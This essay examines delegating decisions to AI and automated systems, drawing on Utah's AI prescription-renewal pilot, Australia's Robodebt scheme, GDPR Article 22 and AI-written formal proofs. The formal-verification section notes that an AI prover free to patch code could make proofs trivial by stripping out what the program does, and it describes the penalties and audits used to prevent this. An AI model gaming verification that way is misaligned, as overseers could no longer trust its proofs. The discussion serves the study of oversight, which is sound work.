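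About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its AI and its doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence yet that patients were benefiting.

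Doctors second-guess the AI in 9% of renewals. Whether it is good enough depends on what would happen without it. A doctor who knows the patient and has the full medical record can see kidney tests, blood pressure readings and notes from a recent hospital stay. The AI has a dispensing record and the patient's answers, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with that doctor. The officials admitted that the missing information matters most for chronic disease.

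But many renewals don't get that much attention. The officials pointed out that a covering doctor often approves a queue of requests without reviewing each one closely, that online clinics renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and that a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and without the AI system some of them may stop taking their medication. Researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

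The officials decided against making access to a patient's full record compulsory because that would have shut out many of the people the pilot might help most. They recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any refuse. This is defensible as long as the list is limited to safe drugs and a doctor approves every renewal. It is harder to defend once doctors no longer approve every renewal, because the AI would still lack the full record.

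### Can a doctor's check replace verification?

Neither company can prove that its AI will prescribe well, so in the early stages both rely on a doctor's approval instead. This works only if the doctor would notice a bad prescription.

Researchers who study how people work with machines have doubted for decades that people are good at checking them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate a task because a machine does it better, and then ask a person to check the machine. The person may be unable to tell whether a decision is right, especially if the machine weighs more information than a person can. Even motivated people cannot watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour. They come to believe that a system that is nearly always right can be left alone, and they lose the skill they need to take over because they no longer practise it.

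A more accurate AI can lead to more wrong prescriptions if it makes the doctor checking it complacent. People rarely become complacent about a visibly poor system, because they expect it to fail. Complacency is worst when a system is very reliable but not reliable enough to go unchecked. Suppose one AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and an alert doctor catches 80% of its errors. Then 2% of patients get a wrong prescription. If a better AI is wrong in only 4% of cases, but the doctor relaxes and catches only 25% of its errors, 3% of patients get a wrong prescription. Once the AI's error rate falls below 2%, patients do better than with the first AI and the alert doctor, even if the doctor catches nothing.

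Experts seem to become complacent as easily as novices, and training does little to prevent it. On this argument, outside special circumstances, a system should not take over a high-stakes decision from a person until it is significantly better than a human at making it. Until then, people can keep making the decision themselves with the help of an obviously fallible tool, or they can give the machine only the parts of the task it does almost perfectly and do the rest themselves.

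An AI that is only as good as a doctor may not be good enough, because the doctor who was supposed to catch its errors will stop checking. The capability condition is therefore stricter. The doctor's failure to check also weakens a common way around the verification condition, which is to let an unverified system decide as long as someone signs off on its decisions.

Much of the evidence comes from pilots, drivers and industrial plant operators, who have to notice a rare fault as it happens. A doctor reviewing a file has more time and must give an answer on every case. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the AI's renewals and called nearly a third of its referrals overcautious, so they were not simply approving its decisions. But they were reviewing a new system in a pilot program that had attracted national attention. If the AI improves until they find only one doubtful renewal in 200,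 they will have much less reason to read the next file closely.

Trials of doctors using AI have given mixed results. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases based on real patients. Those randomly assigned to use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. In the team's earlier trial of diagnosis, with 50 doctors, access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores (76%, compared with 74% without it), although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

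Those trials tested doctors with mostly good advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested the effect of bad advice on 44 doctors, all of whom had 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice had not been altered. So the training did not stop the errors from affecting diagnoses, though the trial was small and used written cases and planted mistakes.

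The most encouraging result comes from a study of 39,849 patient visits in 2025 by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. An AI ran in the background of the medical record and warned clinicians when it detected a possible mistake. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the more important point here is that the clinicians made the decisions and the AI checked them, which is the reverse of Utah's arrangement. The Nairobi arrangement suits people and machines better, because checking thousands of routine decisions is tedious for a person and easy for a machine.

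People may be less ready to hand decisions to an AI than the argument assumes. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) describes a study in which 56 students in Milan, most of them computer scientists, judged an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, the students rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then chose whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or leave the task to it entirely.

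In 217 of the 392 trials, the students rated their trust 3 or 4, the two highest ratings. They still kept control in 172 of these trials (79.3%), nearly always by choosing to check, so high trust and close oversight can go together. But they kept control much less often when they rated their trust 4 (58% of trials) than when they rated it 3 (88%). They also became somewhat more willing to delegate as the session went on, even though their trust did not rise. Chiatti and colleagues treat this last finding as exploratory, and it could reflect tiredness as easily as habit.

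The students only said what they would do, and choosing to check took them no extra time or effort. Unlike the students, a doctor with 80 renewals to review before lunch has a reason to skip the check. What people say they would do is therefore weak evidence compared with what pilots and plant operators have actually done.

Utah could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known errors in with the real ones. The share they caught would estimate d in the formula 3/(nd), and officials could then work out how much a clean record proves. If d fell as the AI improved, they would know that the doctor's approval was becoming a formality.

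### What the physicians' bodies object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. They said patients who get refills without this judgement can spend years on an outdated treatment. The American College of Physicians added that doctors sometimes discover from a refill request that a patient is getting worse. It opposed letting an AI approve renewals unless a doctor reviews them at the time and takes responsibility for them.

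The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already meeting the normal standard of care. This answers the worry about patients in the spring of 2026, but not about the later stages, when a doctor will approve renewals afterward or not at all, and those stages are the purpose of the pilot. The officials' better argument is that the staged design gives them evidence before each step and that they can cancel at any time. They later set up a joint working group with the board. In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

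The physicians' organizations compare the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill, while the officials compare it with the care people actually get. Both kinds of renewal exist, but nobody has good figures on how common each is. A fair trial would randomly assign similar patients to the AI or to their usual way of renewing prescriptions, and count hospital visits and missed doses as well as agreement between doctors.

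### Who is liable

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Better software could improve the first two, but accountability depends on the contracts.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against the company for unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a doctor who is named on a renewal only because the AI system required a named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct dealings with the patient. In the later stages, the doctor named on the bottle may therefore have made no decision about the drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state's promise holds only if the company keeps to the contract's safety and privacy terms, which gives Doctronic a strong reason to follow its own procedures.

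The promise covers only the state's enforcement. A patient who is harmed can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state. But officials found that Doctronic, in its terms of service, said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a patient who had a stroke might have been able to sue but recover very little. In May the officials proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the AI was exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims.

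The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had closed the liability gap by the time it contracted with Nolla. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and Nolla must submit its terms for review before launch.

A company that is liable for its AI's mistakes has a reason to look for them, and it knows far more about the system than any patient or regulator. Liability can therefore partly substitute for verification, but only for harm that someone notices and can trace to the AI. A patient whose blood pressure rises slowly for two years on a dose that a doctor would have changed may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

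## Australia's automated welfare debts: decisions that must be answered for

Between July 2015 and November 2019, an automated system called Robodebt decided whether Australians on welfare owed the government money. They had no choice about this, unlike patients in Utah, who can ask for a doctor if they don't want an AI system to renew their prescriptions. Robodebt acted for the government, so the government was the principal, and the people harmed by the system's mistakes had delegated nothing. A principal has less reason to look for errors when they harm other people than when they could harm the principal, as they could a passenger who picks a bad driverless car.

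According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Dividing a year by 26

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, because the law sets each payment by what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person was asked for evidence that the report had been right. If the person didn't provide it, the system treated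 the difference as undeclared income and the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
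| Apparent undeclared earnings while on benefits | None | A$1,000 |

The system would treat A$13,000 as undeclared earnings. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings in the months she worked, but she was not on benefits then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

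Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their work is casual or has just ended, and the court thought that this should have been obvious to the officials and ministers in charge. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford had warned about it in 2017. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

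Deanna Amato's debt shows what happened when a person did not reply. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to tell the agency she had moved. When she did not reply, it raised a debt of A$2,754, including a 10% penalty. She found out when it took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink could have asked her former employer and bank what she had earned, but it did so only after she went to court. It then put the true overpayment at A$1.48.

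The harm came as much from how Robodebt handled uncertainty as from its arithmetic. When Doctronic's AI is unsure about a prescription, it passes the case to a doctor. Robodebt instead presumed that the person owed money, and she might have to find payslips from several years earlier to prove that she owed nothing. GISWatch reports that Robodebt sent about 20,000 notices a week, and cites an estimate that 20% to 40% were false alarms, which would be 4,000 to 8,000 a week.

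### A program anyone could check

Robodebt did not learn from data, and its central rule was a division followed by a subtraction. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that it was not technically an AI system. It still bears on the argument about delegating to AI because it is an easy case for the verification condition. Anyone could have read the rule, worked out its effects and fixed it. The program did what its designers intended, so even a mathematical proof that it followed its instructions would not have corrected any of the false debts.

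People found the fault before the system started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly earnings. A policy adviser also warned that the debts might be wrong. Robodebt would meet the verification condition if it required only that people *can* find and fix a system's faults, so the condition must also require that someone has the power to fix them and a reason to do so.

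The capability condition does better here, because a defender of the argument can fairly say that, honestly applied, it would have stopped the scheme. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* quotes the Royal Commission's report as saying that before Robodebt, officials had used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that gave some assurance it was reliable. An official with the payslips would have made far fewer mistakes than the program. The department could easily have learned this by running the program on a few hundred old cases for which it already had the payslips.

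Whether the program did the job well, though, depends on what the principal counts as success. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. If success means debt claimed per hour of staff time, no human official could have matched the program.

### Right amount, invalid debt

Even accurate debts could be unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) identifies one group of people whose debts officials later recalculated from better evidence. Some of them owed at least as much as the government had taken. The original decisions were still invalid, because the official or program that made them had no proper evidence that a debt existed.

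So a principal needs legal authority as well as a good delegate, because it can't hand over a power it doesn't have. No official could lawfully have raised a debt from averaged income alone, and giving the task to software didn't change that. Utah first suspended the rules that would have prevented its arrangement and set out in a contract what the AI could do. The Australian government went ahead without the legal change that its own department had said was necessary.

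People also need reasons for decisions made about them. Centrelink wrote to recipients about a difference between its own figures and the tax office's, and asked them to confirm or update the information. If it had written "we have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight", many recipients would have seen at once what was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated decisions work, and release the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Releasing a rule like Robodebt's is easy, but releasing a neural network would achieve less because experts can't read it in the same way.

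An appeal has to be able to change the rule as well as the single decision. Australians could challenge a Robodebt at a tribunal, which rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. If one person in a hundred had appealed and all of them had won, more than 428,000 others would still have faced the same demand. The people who don't appeal are also likely to be those least able to, such as people who are ill or have no fixed address. When an update caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses, the company had to correct the software in all of them, and a shared rule for welfare debts also has to be corrected for everyone. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions.

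These requirements matter most for decisions that take something away. A program that grants a payment to everyone who plainly qualifies can do without most of them, since few people want to contest a decision to pay them.

### Who answered for it

The scheme lasted so long because people misled those who were supposed to check it. In February 2015 ministers received written advice that the proposal needed a change in the law. By March the version for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it to Cabinet, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had reversed.

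In early 2017, after public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, which was the sort of outside check that the verification condition requires. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department, which had paused it, restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people, including Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

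Amato's case ended the scheme. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful. It later promised to cancel every debt that was based on averaging and to refund what it had collected. It had refunded A$707.9 million by June 2021, when the first settlement of a class action added A$112 million.

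Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set aside the first settlement and approved a second, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. The second settlement added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their positions, which no court has tried. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement covers people who became ill after losing someone close to them.

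SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. The money the government has paid back or agreed to pay alone comes to about A$1.4 billion, most of what the whole budget package was supposed to save.

Taxpayers will bear that cost. Officials and ministers suffered damage to their reputations, but only many years after the decisions, and only because a new government set up an inquiry that could obtain the documents. An organisation can name a responsible person for every automated decision and still have nobody who expects to suffer if the system is wrong. Giving an outside body access to the system before complaints pile up would help more than naming someone. The Royal Commission recommended such a body,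 with power to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical faults. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, which the government accepted at least in principle in November 2023. Almost three years later, *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reported on a private member's bill that would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review compulsory.

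### Europe's right to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give her side of the story, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

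The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice closed part of this gap by treating a credit score as a decision in its own right when lenders rely heavily on it. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked the credit agency how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court saw that this would leave the applicant without recourse, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency denied having decided anything.

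In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to reasons. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Article 22 would have applied to a debt like Amato's, which the agency raised without any human looking at her real earnings. No law authorised the practice, so none of the exceptions would have covered it. But Australian law already prohibited debts of this kind, and officials kept raising them for four years. A second prohibition would have helped only if it had brought the debts before a regulator or a court sooner. Having an employee approve each notice is not enough either. Reviewers tend to trust a system that seems to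 work, and an employee instructed to accept averaged income would have approved Amato's debt as well.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal would let the company automate the decision even then. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop this change. The Council was still revising its text in late May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the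 Referee* (2026) objects, from the pro-reform side, that the Council's version gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The Council and the European Parliament both have to agree before Article 22 changes, so the Commission's wording could return.

### Would a perfect system still be disrespectful?

A successor to Robodebt might work from real payslips, have a clear basis in law, explain its decisions, allow appeals and decide as an expert official would. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that giving high-stakes decisions even to a system this good risks degrading human dignity. The argument concerns decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient.

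Susienka's argument begins with what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed because they are moral agents. Someone who faces life in prison, or the refusal of a treatment that could save her, deserves a decision maker who understands what the decision will do to her life and takes responsibility for it. An AI system can't do that, in Susienka's view, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. If an official passes on the system's decision without making it her own, nobody has taken responsibility for it, even if it is correct.

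Susienka thinks the people who hand over decisions also lose something. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is right. If software applies the law, people have fewer occasions to ask. This part of the argument fits Robodebt quite well. An official who had to telephone people like Amato and defend their debts, one after another, would soon have doubted averaging. But her doubts alone would not have been enough, and the Royal Commission also recommended that managers set up ways to hear and respond to frontline staff.

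One could reply that human officials are opaque and biased too. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and a judge who dislikes a defendant can still write a respectable judgment. In the Robodebt affair, the program's rule was simple, but people hid it from Cabinet and misled the Ombudsman. Someone who has been treated with contempt at a welfare office may find an online form more respectful.

Susienka's partial answer to this is that software carries the biases of the people who choose its data and goals. For example, COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it disputes many of the criticisms. The point about bias is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines are neutral, but it doesn't show that officials treat people better. Susienka also objects that a statistical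 judgement concerns people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That goes too far, because a doctor who knows that a drug harms one in three patients with a certain condition knows something important about the next patient who has it.

The reply doesn't defeat the dignity claim, which doesn't depend on humans being more accurate or less biased. But Robodebt supports the claim less than it might seem to. The Royal Commission found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", and many of them had been wrongly accused, which is degrading whether a person or a program does it. To test Susienka's claim, we need a case in which someone really does owe the money. If a woman receives a correct and courteous automated letter about a A$300 overpayment, with a phone number to ring if she disagrees, it is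 hard to see how this harms her dignity. But if a program correctly decides that the state should take her children away, most people would think that someone ought to have met her face to face. The objection is therefore persuasive for a fairly small class of decisions, for which meeting the capability condition would never be enough.

Susienka doesn't ask for a ban even there. People who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and Susienka would not necessarily stop them from having one. This makes a human decision a right that the person affected may give up. The right would need funding, because someone with rent due on Friday will usually take a program's answer today over an official's answer in eight months, whatever she thinks about dignity.

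## Software with machine-checked proofs: trusting the result instead of the maker

Some work is hard to do but easy to check, and a principal can delegate such work to someone she doesn't trust. If a stranger tells her that 2,021 is the product of 43 and 47, she can multiply the two numbers herself, and it doesn't matter how the stranger found them. Formal verification makes some claims about software checkable in this way. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it.

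### Checking the proof instead of the prover

Besides the program and its specification, formal verification needs three things:

1. A formal model of the computer states what each instruction does, which gives "running the program" a precise mathematical meaning.
2. The proof shows that the program meets the specification in that model. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.
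3. The checker, a small separate program, tests every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Suppose a program adds a whole number to itself, and its specification requires the result to be even. In the model, the program turns x into x + x. A short proof covers every whole number, because x + x = 2x and twice a whole number is even.

The prover, which writes the proof, can be careless or even hostile. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. A bad prover can waste computing time, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. This makes the loss L close to zero in the formula for when to delegate, L / (G + L), so the principal needs almost no confidence in the prover's aims. She doesn't need evidence of its ability either, because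 an incompetent prover never produces a proof that passes.

She does have to trust the other parts. For the 123 libraries, *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem statements, the models of the processor and of Linux, the checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker relies on. Checkers can have bugs. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker whose developers proved it sound and then ran it alongside another checker on about 64 million corrupted proofs. Keel never crashed, but some inputs made the other checker perform a calculation that the C programming language leaves undefined.

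### From twenty person-years to 102 days

The standard example of verification by human experts is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all other programs may do. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its developers used a tool called Isabelle/HOL to prove that the code does what its specification says. They kept the kernel small by moving complex parts such as memory management outside it, which the proof doesn't cover. Lim and colleagues estimate that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

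EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for each program. But a direct comparison with seL4 makes the new method look better than it is, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel is supposed to do, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a test program doesn't crash.

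In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they worked with AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. If both worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with twenty person-years for a kernel of similar size. However, the theorems proved about the two kernels differ. The xv6 theorem does not establish, for example, that one program can't leak data to another.

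Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not inspect the 1.6 million lines of proof, because the checker had done so. The agents did most of the proving in this project, but people still had to decide what was worth proving. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and much of the structure, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### What an ordered list leaves out

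Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the specification improves.

| The output must | A program that meets this | Output for the list 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
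| Be in order | Returns an empty list | Nothing |
| Be in order and as long as the input | Repeats the first number | 2, 2, 2 |
| Also contain exactly the values in the input | Keeps the right values but may change how often each appears | 1, 1, 2 |
| Be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | Sorts the list | 1, 2, 2 |

In symbols, the last specification requires y<sub>1</sub> ≤ y<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ y<sub>n</sub> for the output y, and that every value occurs equally often in y and in the input. It still permits a program that takes a thousand years to finish, or one that also sends a copy of the list to a stranger. A prover could meet any of the first three specifications with a flawless proof even though the specification is wrong, just as Robodebt faithfully applied a wrong rule.

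The main theorem about xv6 has the same gap as the empty list example, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge. It states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of several listed error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. They ran the kernel as an ordinary test and saw that it does print, which the proof had not shown.

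Somebody therefore has to read the specification, and specifications can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the checker takes as given. That is 250 times less to read, but still a lot to read carefully. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, reports that when it used Claude to formalise a proof from a research paper, writing the definitions and theorem statements that people had to audit took more human effort than the proofs did. Most of the time went into making Claude's definitions legible.

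Testing can help here too. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, together with a proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. OpenNET reports that when the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The 850 or so mismatches were known edge cases. These tests gave evidence that the specification describes the real Python, which a proof could not provide.

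### What Claude's proofs cover

Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing specifications by hand by using the fuzz tests that come with many open-source libraries. These tests feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each test has a short program, the harness, that passes the input to the library. The developers compiled a library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. A tool then combined this program with the models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem. The theorem is, in essence, that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 such programs, and a checker called Rocq accepted them.

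The size limit matters because some of the bugs Claude found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing seldom reaches. The theorem doesn't rule out a similar bug that needs 65 megabytes. The developers can raise the limit, but then they need a new proof.

Relying on existing tests leaves a larger gap. Lim and colleagues built a small example in which a library hands out a file in pieces. The harness opens the file, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof would show that this sequence never goes wrong. But a program might read 40 bytes from a 64-byte file, then ask for 40 more when only 24 remain. The library compares the request with the size of the whole file instead of with what is left, so it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. Errors like this can expose whatever the computer has stored next to the file, such as a password.

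The example is artificial, but the gap is common. For 29 of the real libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions a library offers appear in its harness. The share averaged 22%, and was 6.5% for cjson, a library for reading a common data format. They wrote new harnesses that make any legal sequence of calls and cover 89% of the functions on average, and testing with these revealed new bugs. They released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder because a prover can no longer follow one fixed sequence of steps and must find a property that stays true however many calls came before. In the file example, the property is that the reading position never passes the end of the file.

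The theorems also cover a simpler environment than the one most people use. The model is limited to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, and it leaves out hardware faults. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are other processor designs. Leip's team has since proved a security property of a program on x86, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the processor is the same model as the one in their development machine.

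Users still have to trust the maker wherever Claude changed the software it was verifying. When Claude found a bug, it could patch the library and then prove the theorem about the patched version. A prover that is free to change the program could make the proof easy by removing what the program does, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change. These are ordinary ways to supervise a delegate whose aims may differ from the principal's. Someone who distrusts these methods can rely only on the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, which Anthropic said it was publishing.

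Bugs can also come from code underneath the verified part. kirancodes.me describes a version of the compression program zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the zlib code but did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

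People disagree about how much such gaps matter. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the company Cryspen after a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. Calling it a bug in that component was technically accurate, but the users' data was still wrong. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* replies that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from most of the code and let testers concentrate on the rest. That is a good reason to verify software, but it doesn't justify telling users that the whole product is verified.

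### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the easiest place to separate trust in a result from trust in its maker, because the specification is often one sentence. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a complete machine-checked proof of it. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. People had taken months to check Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, which was only 129 pages long.

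On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten. That success rate would be dangerous in a doctor, but a mathematician with the same rate is very useful if a checker can pick out the successes.

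But only about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody has to read the other 400 or so. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A checker would reject a proof with a wrong sign that a tired reader might miss. But if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

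### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from programs to what AI systems do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world outside it. The safety specification says which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a limit on how often something goes wrong.

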